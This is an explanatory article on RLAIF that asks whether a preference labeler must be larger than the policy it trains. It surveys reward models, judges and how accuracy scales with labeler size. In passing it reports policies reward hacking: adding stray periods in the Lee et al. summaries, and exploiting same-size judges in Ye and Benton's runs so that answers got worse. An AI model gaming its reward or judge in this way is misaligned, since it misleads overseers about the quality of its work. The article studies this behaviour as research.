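# Must an AI preference labeler be larger than the model it trains?

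## What is an AI preference labeler, and what does "larger than the policy" mean?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the judgments of another. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. The other, the labeler, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training pushes the policy toward the kind of answer the labeler picks. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the comparing. It dates from *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote roughly ten principles in plain language and had a model choose the less harmful of two answers under those principles.

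Developers have mostly used a labeler that is larger than the policy. Whether it has to be larger is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer partly because "labeler" and "larger" can each mean several things.

### From one Reddit post to a trained policy

Summarizing Reddit posts is a standard test for these methods. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took posts whose writers had added a short summary, collected competing summaries from several models, and hired people to choose between them. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) kept the task and data but replaced the people with a language model.

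In one of their posts, someone who adopted two kittens found that the agency's foster home had infected them with a parasite. The writer wants the adoption fee back, although the agency had disclaimed liability for vet bills. Summary 1 includes the disclaimer, the diagnosis of Giardia two days later, and the question of how to recover the fee. Summary 2 is much shorter and includes only the parasite and the question about reimbursement.

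The labeler's prompt first defines a good summary (coherent, accurate, covering the main points), then gives the post and the two summaries and asks for an explanation of which is better. In this case the labeler's explanation favored Summary 1 as coherent and accurate, with good coverage. Lee and colleagues then append the explanation to the prompt and record the probabilities that the labeler assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word. These probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, are the label. They repeat the process with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results, because labelers tend to favor one position regardless of content.

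This verdict is less reliable than it looks. Lee and colleagues treat the Giardia diagnosis as a hallucination, so the labeler had praised the accuracy of a summary that contains an invented fact. When they sampled the labeler's explanation with more randomness, it chose Summary 2 instead, but credited that summary with the Giardia detail, which appears only in Summary 1. Any single label may be wrong, so the method relies on having many of them. The dataset here has about 92,000 pairs.

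In the next step a reward model learns from those labels to give any summary a score. It does so by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\phi(x_i, a_i) - s_\phi(x_i, b_i)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of labeled pairs, $x_i$ the post in pair $i$, $a_i$ the summary that the labeler preferred, $b_i$ the other one, and $s_\phi$ the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ assigns. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred summary one point above the other, it gives that summary a 73% chance of being preferred, and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the preferred summary one point below, the pair adds 1.31. Only the difference between the two scores affects the loss. With a soft label such as 0.6 and 0.4, the loss includes both orderings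 of the pair, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't involve the labeler. The policy writes a new summary of a post, the reward model scores the finished text, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

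Some pipelines don't use a reward model. Lee and colleagues also tried having the labeler grade each new summary from 1 to 10 during training and using the grade as the reward. A labeler that works inside the training loop like this is a judge.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which also skips the reward model. DPO defines an answer's score as a constant times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the starting model's. With this score, the loss above trains the policy directly, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

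### Four models whose sizes can differ

The fourth component is the gold evaluator, a stronger reference used to check whether the policy has improved. It is needed because a rising reward during training shows only that the policy has learned to get higher rewards. The gold evaluator can be a panel of people, an answer key or a larger model.

"The labeler was larger" therefore compares only two of the several models involved. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the labeler was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, while the reward model and the policy were both PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The large model influenced the policy only through a reward model of the policy's own size. Stiennon and colleagues also used the same size for the reward model and the policy, either 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. But people supplied the labels, so their results are not evidence that a model can be trained without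 a stronger source of judgment.

The labeler is also often confused with the gold evaluator. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO on preferences derived from GPT-4's scores, then measured its chat ability on benchmarks also scored by GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) deliberately used the same model in both roles to keep the training and test preferences consistent. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a policy has learned GPT-4's preferences, but it can't expose a mistake that GPT-4 makes in both roles.

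Two experiments from October 2026 keep the roles separate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing with judges, policies and a gold evaluator all from the Qwen3 family of open models. The gold evaluator was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. It agrees with 79% of held-out votes, but this doesn't show how well it rates stories that a policy wrote after long training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school math problems, where an answer key determines which answers are correct.

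| Study | Labeler | Reward model | Policy | Gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | People | 1.3B or 6.7B | Same as reward model | People |
| Lee and colleagues, main experiment | PaLM 2 Large | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | People |
| Tunstall and colleagues | GPT-4 | None (DPO) | 7B | GPT-4, on chat benchmarks |
| Raychev and colleagues | Judges, 0.6B to 14B | None (DPO) | 0.6B to 8B | 32B model |
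| Wang | Judges, 0.6B to 8B | None | 0.5B and 1.5B | Answer key |

(B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.)

### What "larger" can mean

"Larger" most plainly means having more parameters, but nobody outside Google can state the parameter counts for the best-known experiments. TechCrunch reported at PaLM 2's launch in May 2023 that Google had not given any. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at DeepMind, told reporters that parameter count was not a useful way to think about what a model can do. The class names "Large" and "Extra-Small" therefore give the order of the models' sizes, but not whether the labeler was five or a hundred times the policy's size.

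Parameter count is also used as a proxy for skill at judging the task, but it is an imperfect one. Wang measured judges by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On answers from the 1.5B policy, a judge of equal size reached 0.677, while a judge from a newer family with 0.39 times the policy's parameters reached 0.702. Wang computed no interval for that difference, so it is safer to treat it as a tie, but even a tie shows that the smaller model is not necessarily the worse judge. On answers from the 0.5B policy, an 8B Llama judge scored 0.842 and a 3B Qwen2.5 judge 0.844. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AUC rose with size, from 0.740 at 1.5B to 0.844 at 3B and 0.885 at 7B. Size seems to predict skill decently within a family but poorly across families.

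"Larger" can also stand for access to better information. A small labeler trained on labels from humans or a stronger model picks up some of their judgment. Raychev and colleagues trained all their judges on labels from the 32B gold evaluator. Their 4B judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 60.0% of story pairs before training and 83.2% after. The training method also mattered, since teaching the same 4B model to imitate a 32B model's written reasoning got it only to 64.7%. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes a small, task-specific labeler that supervised a 1.3B policy more effectively than GPT-4 did with prompting alone.

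When one of Raychev and colleagues' 4B judges trains an 8B policy, a smaller model is supervising a larger one, but that description is rather misleading because the labels used to create the judge came from a model four times the policy's size. The hard case for supervision is a labeler that is smaller and less skilled than the policy and has no better source of information to draw on. Few experiments test this case cleanly, and many that seem to test it rely on a stronger model or a human dataset at an earlier stage.

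### Why people expected the labeler to be larger

Much of the early work on AI feedback was distillation, the practice of copying a strong model's abilities into a smaller one. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that "we assume access to a larger teacher model". They took 64,000 prompts with four model answers each, had GPT-4 score every answer, and paired the top-scoring answer with a random one of the other three for training. Lee and colleagues also describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation. If the purpose is to transfer judgment, it makes sense to start with the model that has better judgment. There was direct evidence that judgment improves with scale, since Bai and colleagues had found that more capable models are markedly better at identifying harmful answers.

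Sharma and colleagues tested how much of the benefit was transfer of this kind. Popular open pipelines first trained a model to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then refined it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The refinement often added more than ten percentage points to the policy's win rate against a fixed older model. But when GPT-4 also wrote the answers, imitation alone matched or beat the whole pipeline. Sharma and colleagues attribute virtually all of the apparent gain from AI feedback to the gap between the two GPT models. This could mean that a stronger labeler is essential, since without a gap there is little left to transfer. It could equally mean that those pipelines were poorly suited to showing any other kind of gain.

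The assumption that a labeler must be larger than the policy was never universal. Bai and colleagues presented their method as self-improvement, and the idea that a model might usefully judge its own answers is as old as RLAIF.

### What depends on the answer

AI labelers are of interest partly because they cost less than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a GPT-4 label for a pair of Reddit summaries cost about $0.06, including labeling the pair in both orders, against $0.67 for a human label. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a much wider gap, with a human preference costing $1 to more than $10 and an AI one under a cent. At those prices, even a very large labeler is cheap if it labels each pair once and isn't needed after that.

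A judge is different because it has to run throughout training. In Raychev and colleagues' set-up, each training step draws two answers to each of 192 prompts, and the judge compares every pair in both orders. A main run of roughly 460 steps therefore requires about 177,000 verdicts, and a judge that writes out its reasoning generates much more text for each one. Lee and colleagues chose the Extra-Small model as their judge to save computation. Developers would need much less computation if a small judge were good enough.

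The other reason to care is safety. A company training a mid-sized model can use a bigger one as its labeler, but whoever trains the most capable model has no bigger one to use. That developer has to rely on people, the model itself, or weaker models, perhaps given better information. Bai and colleagues proposed AI feedback partly as a way to oversee systems that exceed human ability, provided that the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to that of the system it supervises and that the supervisor remains aligned with its developers' intentions. If the labeler had to be larger than the policy, the first condition could not be met for the most capable models. This gives some weight to Lee and colleagues' finding, which they list among their main contributions, that a policy improved with a labeler no larger than itself.

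## Can a labeler the same size as the policy train it?

A labeler the same size as the policy can train it, at least on some tasks. The best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who repeated their summarization experiment with a labeler in the policy's size class, then ran a version in which that labeler graded answers during training. Both times, human raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting one. Other same-size experiments have gone less well, and in one, a 7B labeler's verdicts on harmful answers were wrong more than half the time.

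### Replacing the large labeler

Lee and colleagues made the initial policy by fine-tuning PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS) on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries. This fine-tuned model was also the baseline for every comparison. In the same-size version, an XS model replaced PaLM 2 Large as the labeler, and the labeling procedure stayed the same.

A reward model, also XS, was trained on the new labels. On held-out pairs, it gave the option humans preferred a higher score 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the reward model trained on Large's labels and 79.3% for one trained on human labels. The same-size policy therefore trained on a noticeably less accurate reward signal.

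The training algorithm was REINFORCE, one of the oldest in reinforcement learning. The policy samples a summary while a second model predicts the reward that the policy is likely to get. If the actual reward is higher than predicted, the update makes that summary more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. The policy maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[(1-\beta)\, r(x, y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

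where $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over summaries has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$, here 0.05, sets the weight of this penalty for drifting.

Three raters ranked the summaries of each test post without ties. They preferred the same-size policy to the baseline 68% of the time. The policy trained on Large's labels beat the baseline 71% of the time, but the difference between the two rates is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07).

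Both policies won partly because their summaries were longer. The policy trained on Large's labels wrote 164 characters on average and the baseline 132, and raters tend to favor longer summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, it predicted a 59% win rate over the baseline for both policies. This correction may be too harsh, since a longer summary can be better because it includes more of the post. Even so, about half of the same-size policy's margin over an even split is associated with length.

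### Grading answers during training

In the direct version, the same instruction-tuned XS model (one trained to follow requests in general) acted as a judge. Rather than take a single grade from it, Lee and colleagues recorded the probability that it gave to each grade from 1 to 10 and used the weighted average as the reward, after rescaling it to lie between −1 and 1:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i \mid x, y)$$

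A judge that gives probability 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8 produces an average score of 7.1. The average is finer than a single grade, so two summaries that would both get a 7 can still receive different rewards.

| Comparison | Task | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large labeler vs. baseline | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| Same-size labeler vs. baseline | Summaries | 68% | 59% |
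| Same-size judge vs. baseline | Summaries | 74% | 65% |
| Same-size judge vs. same-size labeler | Summaries | 60% | 56% |
| Same-checkpoint judge vs. baseline | Helpful dialogue | 66% | Not reported |

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the judge's advantage over the same-size labeler. The reward model may copy the labeler's judgment imperfectly. It also becomes outdated, because it learns from summaries written before training but must score text that looks less and less like them.

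The policy trained with the small judge also did better against the baseline than the policy trained with the much larger labeler through a reward model. There is no reported head-to-head comparison of the two policies, so I would not rely heavily on this result, but it suggests that how a labeler's judgments are used in training can matter as much as the labeler's size.

For helpful dialogue, the starting policy and the judge were the same checkpoint, which makes this strict self-improvement. Raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for length, but this is less of a worry here than it would be for summaries. On the same dialogue task, the policy trained on Large's labels won 63% of the time, and 61% at equal length, so length seems to have had a small effect.

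### How much the result can bear

The three-point gap has a p-value of 0.07, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. The labelers may therefore not be equally good, since the data are compatible with anything from no difference to an advantage of about six points for the large labeler. The exact tie at 59% is also uncertain. In a separate evaluation of a policy trained on Large's labels with the same prompt, raters preferred it to the baseline 67% of the time, or 63% at equal length, compared with 71% and 59% in the first comparison. The experiment is good evidence that a same-size labeler produces a real gain, but weak evidence about how much a larger one would add.

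Lee and colleagues point out that the summarization experiment was also not strict self-improvement. The labeler and the policy were both XS models, but the labeler was instruction-tuned and the policy was fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. The labeler's prompt resembled instructions for human raters, and the researchers had picked it because Large's labels agreed best with human preferences when it used that prompt. The prompt therefore added a little human judgment, though far less than tens of thousands of human labels would have.

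I think the choice of checkpoint matters more. For each trained policy, the researchers took four checkpoints with high rewards, asked an off-the-shelf language model how often each one beat the baseline, read about a dozen examples themselves, and kept the checkpoint that looked best. So although the labeler supplied the training signal, an outside model and a few people helped decide where to stop. A developer with no stronger evaluator would have to choose the stopping point some other way. The policies had also picked up odd habits, such as ending summaries with stray periods and spaces. The researchers suspected this was reward hacking and removed the stray characters before showing the summaries to raters.

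Summaries are also fairly easy to judge, because the labeler can see the whole post and needs little outside knowledge. The XS labeler agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of pairs, but Lee and colleagues measured this only on pairs where the human raters had been confident, so the figure probably overstates its accuracy on all pairs. On the same dataset, Lin, Li and colleagues found in *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) that a 70B Llama model's labels became less accurate as the human raters' confidence fell.

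The tasks are somewhat selected too. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement after correction for length.

### Constitutional AI was probably a same-size case

Bai and colleagues appear to have trained a 52B policy with a 52B labeler, though they never state the size of the labeler, which they call the feedback model, in their main experiments. They describe it as typically a pretrained language model, and say elsewhere that "the language model itself" generates the harmlessness labels. Their main reinforcement learning runs used 52B policies, and they also report how well calibrated the "52B RL-CAI labels" were.

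Bai and colleagues used different checkpoints for the labeler and the policy. The policy started from a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on revised, less harmful answers. In the variant where the labeler reasons before giving its verdict, they used a labeler already trained on human feedback for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policies significantly more harmless than the starting model and than policies trained on human feedback. The comparison with human feedback needs some care because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with a harmful request over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had favored evasion. The same-size labeler also supplied only part of the reward model's training data, about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. Humans supplied the other 135,000 or so, for helpfulness.

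Bai and colleagues also found that training for too long made policies overly harsh, or led them to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. When the labeler reasoned before choosing a label, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% made the policy's answers less extreme.

### A same-size labeler that mostly failed

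Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) came closest to a controlled test at a smaller scale in *RLCD*. They trained LLaMA-7B, a base model with no instruction tuning, with preferences from either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B on three tasks: avoiding harm, being helpful and outlining stories. In the 7B version, the same base model was the starting policy, the labeler and the starting point for the reward model.

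The 7B labeler did poorly. A reward model trained on its labels agreed with human preferences on 60.6% of helpfulness pairs and only 35.6% of harmlessness pairs, where chance is 50%. With the 30B labeler, agreement was 66.2% on helpfulness and 45.7% on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small base model asked which answer is "less harmful" may favor the more harmful one because the prompt contains the word "harmful". Adding worked examples to the prompt raised harmlessness agreement to 40.6% with the 7B labeler and 57.0% with the 30B labeler, which was above chance only for the larger one.

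Yang and colleagues compared the trained policies with the untrained model indirectly, by comparing each with a policy trained by their own method, contrastive distillation. In the table, GPT-4 is the evaluator, and a lower number means that the contrastive distillation policy did better.

| Opponent of the contrastive policy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B preference data: untrained model | 82.8% | 90.7% | 76.0% |
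| 7B preference data: policy trained on 7B labels | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| 30B preference data: untrained model | 78.9% | 81.3% | 55.7% |
| 30B preference data: policy trained on 30B labels | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |

The policy trained on labels from the 7B model lost about as often as the untrained model, though it made a small gain on helpfulness. The policy trained on labels from the 30B model was far more competitive. Human raters, who judged 200 pairs per match-up, produced broadly similar results. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the policy trained on 7B labels replied only that he "was an American inventor and businessman".

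By one measure, however, the same-size labeler helped on both tasks. Yang and colleagues scored final answers with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. The untrained model got 0.26 on harmlessness and −1.01 on helpfulness, while the policy trained on 7B labels got 1.11 and 0.06. On harmlessness it also slightly beat the policy trained on 30B labels, which got 0.98. I doubt good judgment explains the harmlessness result, because the labels were worse than chance. The 7B-labeled policy's answers to harmlessness prompts averaged 42 tokens (word fragments), against 67 for the untrained model, and shorter answers leave less room for harm. Still, given these gains, it is fairer to say that the 7B labeler mostly failed than that it failed completely.

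The contrastive method got a usable training signal from the 7B model. Yang and colleagues prompted the model for a harmless answer and then for a harmful one, and marked the first as preferred without having any model judge the pair. When they had the 7B model label the same pairs instead, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels 86% of the time on both harmlessness and helpfulness. At that size, LLaMA was much better at producing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart afterward. With a 30B model, the two kinds of label worked about equally well on those tasks, and the model's judgments worked better on story outlines.

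### Why the results differ

PaLM 2 XS and LLaMA-7B were both labelers of the policy's own size, so relative size can't explain why one worked and the other mostly didn't. The XS labeler had instruction tuning, a detailed prompt and room to reason before answering, while the LLaMA labeler was a base model that had to pick an option immediately. The tasks also differed, and XS may have been the larger model, though its parameter count is unknown. Each of these differences would affect how well the labeler judges, which seems to be what matters. Results from Lin and colleagues are consistent with this. When they reran ordinary AI labeling with a 70B labeler for a 2B policy, it matched or beat the contrastive method on harmlessness and summaries and was only a point behind on helpfulness.

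Newer models haven't made same-size judging reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of a 9B policy as its judge on four tests of social understanding, and checked the results against human annotations or reference answers. Averaged over three training runs, scores rose by 2.1 points on recognizing intentions, 2.5 on sentiment and 2.0 on following a user's preferences, but fell by 2.7 on detecting humor.

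The frozen copy did much better when Ong and colleagues had it write specific claims that would favor one answer over another, for example that a speaker's tone contradicts the words. It then checked each claim against the recording or text, and they rewarded the policy for the answer with the most support. Gains ranged from 3.2 to 30.7 points, with no larger model involved.

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), a 7B vision-language model also improved overall with a 7B judge, but a 34B judge gave more consistent gains across benchmarks.

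In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) compared training with a same-size judge to training with a much stronger one. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write research plans, using the same model as the judge in each case. Much stronger Claude Opus models served as gold evaluators. Training directly on Opus's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Training with the same-size judges achieved 8% and 39% of those gains, or roughly 3 and 7 points.

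The benchmark is demanding because the comparison policy was trained on the evaluator's own scores. But the same-size results are a best case, because Ye and Benton checked the policy with Opus every 50 to 100 steps and stopped training when its score began to fall. The 8B judge recovered about 80% of the gap after they fine-tuned it on Opus's written assessments and kept updating it during training, so its size alone was not the limit.

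### What this means for supervision

A labeler the same size as the policy can improve it if the labeler judges the task better than chance. The gain may be small, and a 7B base model may not beat chance on a task like judging harmlessness. It is worth checking a labeler's judgments against a few hundred human ones before training on them.

These experiments provide little evidence about a policy that has outgrown its labeler. In each, the two started out roughly equal, and the gains came from limited training, often with a penalty for drifting from the starting model or with a stronger evaluator choosing when to stop. Ye and Benton's work comes closest to testing this. Their policies began to exploit their same-size judges within a few hundred steps. From then on, more training against the judge made the answers worse by Opus's scores, and the researchers found this difficult to reverse.

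## How does labeling accuracy change with labeler size?

Labeling accuracy rises with labeler size. Labelers that work only from a prompt improve steeply up to a few tens of billions of parameters, while those trained on preference labels start higher and usually gain less from each increase in size. In one comparison, a trained 4B model matched a prompt-only model with 700 times as many parameters.

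### Labelers that work from a prompt

Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2 label a few thousand pairs of Reddit summaries, with no training for the task. They counted how often each model picked the summary that a human rater had preferred. Large agreed with the rater on 78.0% of pairs, Small on 73.8% and XS on 62.7%. Random guessing would agree on about 50%, so XS beat chance by less than half as much as Large did.

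Stiennon and colleagues estimate that human raters agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in this dataset, slightly below Large's 78.0% accuracy. This comparison favors Large because its score excludes pairs on which raters were unsure, while the human estimate covers the whole dataset.

Accuracy also depends on the task and the prompt. With the best prompt for each task, Large agreed with human preferences on 69.1% of helpful-dialogue pairs and 72.1% of harmless-dialogue pairs. Adding eight worked examples to its summarization prompt cut its accuracy from 77.4% to 69.8%, a bigger drop than switching to Small caused. The size comparison used the prompt chosen for Large, so XS might have done somewhat better with a prompt chosen for it.

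### Position bias

Some of XS's weakness is position bias, a tendency to favor one slot. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders because of this bias. A labeler that judges only the content should pick the same summary both times, so the slot it picks should change. Large picked the same slot both times in 18% of pairs, Small in 21% and XS in 56%. When XS did this, it picked the second slot 99% of the time. Small also leaned toward the second slot, while Large leaned toward the first.

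Averaging the two orders cancels the lean, but at a cost. Take an invented pair in which the content favors summary B by an amount $c$, while the second slot attracts the labeler by an amount $b$, both in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for B divided by the probability against). The averaged probability for B is

$$\bar{p}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(c+b) + \sigma(c-b)\big]$$

where the first term comes from the pass with B second and the other from the pass with B first. Let $c$ be 0.5. A labeler with no lean gives B 62% in either order. A labeler with a strong lean, $b = 3$, gives B 97% when B comes second and 8% when B comes first, for an average of 52%.

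B still wins on content alone, but the label now favors it only slightly. With a 62% label, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores B 0.5 points above the other summary. With a 52% label, the best gap is 0.09, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the pair. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect how weak the label is, because Lee and colleagues count an averaged label as correct whenever it puts more than half its weight on the human's choice, whether that weight is 52% or 97%.

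Suppose that, even after averaging, a labeler's labels are coin flips on the pairs where position bias made it stick to one slot. By a rough calculation, Large would then have to be right on about 84% of the remaining pairs to reach its overall score, Small on 80% and XS on 79%. On that assumption, XS scores lower mainly because content determines its choice in only 44% of pairs, and these are presumably the easier ones.

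Bai and colleagues (2022) found that more capable models are better judges, based partly on 438 multiple-choice questions that each asked for the better of two replies in a conversation. They wrote 217 of these questions, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness, because models already got well over 90% of an older set right. Reasoning before answering helped the larger models significantly. They also compared the models with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Because accuracy rose with size, they suggested that models larger than 52B parameters would be competitive with these reward models without being trained on the labels.

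### Where the rise levels off

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of sizes in *JudgeProfile*. They collected pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, whose reference labels come from people, AI models or benchmark criteria. They then measured how often 21 untrained judges agreed with those labels on 11,765 test pairs. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 47.9% at 0.8B to 59.3% at 2B, 63.8% at 4B, 66.7% at 9B and 70.8% at 27B, but the 122B and 397B models scored slightly lower, at 69.0% and 69.1%.

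Size may still matter above 27B, despite the plateau. The two largest Qwen3.5 models are mixtures of experts that use only about 10 and 17 billion parameters on each token, according to their names, so by that count they are smaller than the 27B model. Cao and colleagues had also used the 27B model to screen the collection, keeping pairs on which its judgments stayed the same when the order changed, and this may have raised its score. The labels could also be limiting every judge's accuracy, since the best of the 21, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, reached only 72.7%.

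The smallest models again show position bias. When Cao and colleagues asked which of two answers had more of a given quality, the 0.8B and 2B models chose the second answer about 80% of the time, even after the order was swapped. The 0.8B model scored below chance partly because verdicts that the researchers' software couldn't parse counted as errors.

Benchmarks that compare judges from different families find a weaker link between size and judging ability, as Wang did. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found its most human-like judges mainly between 30B and 72B and concluded that training and architecture matter more than parameter count. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested judges on debate speeches and found that models above 7B generally did better, but Qwen models of 7B and 14B outperformed GPT-4o.

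Within a model family, accuracy and consistency also don't always improve together. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested Qwen3 judges of 8B, 14B and 32B and found that larger models were not consistently less likely to change their verdicts when the prompt was reworded. The smaller models were, however, more likely to fail an earlier check of whether they gave the same verdict when the prompt stayed the same.

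### Labelers trained on human preferences

Training a labeler considerably changes how its accuracy varies with size. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) replaced the last layer of each Qwen2.5 model with one that outputs a single score, then trained the whole model on human preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. Their standard set-up used 30% of each dataset's human labels, or roughly 10,500 pairs for each of the two dialogue tasks. They tested each labeler against human labels it hadn't seen.

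| Labeler size | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.5% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| 1.5B | 65.9% | 64.7% | 61.0% | 63.9% |
| 3B | 66.6% | 65.3% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

A labeler with fourteen times as many parameters was 3.2 points more accurate. That small trend is uncertain, since the 0.5B model's accuracy on harmlessness was 63.5% in this experiment and 65.3% in another from the same paper. OPT-125M, a much older and smaller model, scored 67.2% on harmlessness with the same share of the labels, about the same as the 7B Qwen model. The training method mattered more than size. OPT-125M and the 0.5B Qwen model averaged 53.8% accuracy when trained with DPO and 64.8% with the Bradley-Terry loss.

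Afzali and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends little on size because choosing between two answers is fairly simple. That may be part of the reason, but their labelers were probably not close to the highest accuracy possible on the task. Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS as a reward model on all the human labels in their training sets, and it reached 72.1% accuracy on harmless dialogue and 76.0% on helpful dialogue. The two studies used different splits of the data, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide. Still, a bigger model may need more labels than Afzali and colleagues supplied before its extra capacity improves accuracy.

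Larger labelers also did better in studies with much larger training sets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports on reward models trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the Qwen3 models scored 68.8% at 0.6B, 72.1% at 1.7B, 74.9% at 4B and 76.2% at 8B. On RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, the same four models averaged 74.4%, 78.7%, 81.6% and 82.6%, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). For *WorldPM* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained preference models from 1.5B to 72B on about 15 million examples and found that test loss follows a power law in model and dataset size, much as it does for language models in general. So size helps trained labelers, and probably helps more when there is enough data.

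Model family still matters about as much as size. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored 82.5% on the helpfulness and harmlessness test. It beat Qwen3 8B by almost as much as Qwen3 8B beat Qwen3 0.6B.

Cao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they scored the same models on the same pairs before and after training. Fine-tuning on about 35,000 labels raised the 4B model from 63.8% to 72.9%, the 9B model from 66.7% to 73.5% and the 27B model from 70.8% to 75.7%. The gap between 4B and 27B shrank from 7.0 points to 2.7, and the trained 4B model matched the untrained Kimi K3. Some of this gain must come from learning patterns specific to each dataset. Longer answers tend to win in one of the 17 sources and lose in another, and general judging skill would not tell a labeler which source a pair came from.

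### Reading a judgment out of a small model

Asking a model for a verdict in a prompt can also understate how well it can judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtained verdicts from the same Qwen3 models in three ways. The judge in their task decides whether a single answer to a question meets one criterion, such as giving the exact installation command, which differs slightly from choosing between two answers. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts.

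The simplest way to get a label is to prompt the model to write "Yes" or "No". Xie and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, much as Lee and colleagues did with "1" and "2".

The remaining way is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Xie and colleagues ran the question, answer and criterion through the model and took the hidden state $h$ of the last token at one layer. The probe then computes

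$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer meets the criterion, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is an offset. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ until $p$ matches GPT-4o's verdicts. The language model itself stays frozen, so the probe can only pick up information that is already there.

Xie and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of held-out questions. On the general questions, which they call PointRubric, they scored each judge by the share of criteria on which it matched GPT-4o, counting mandatory criteria three times as much as the others. On the science questions, they used macro-F1, which weights "Yes" and "No" verdicts equally so that a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one.

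| Qwen3 size | General: written | General: probabilities | General: probe | Science: written | Science: probabilities | Science: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

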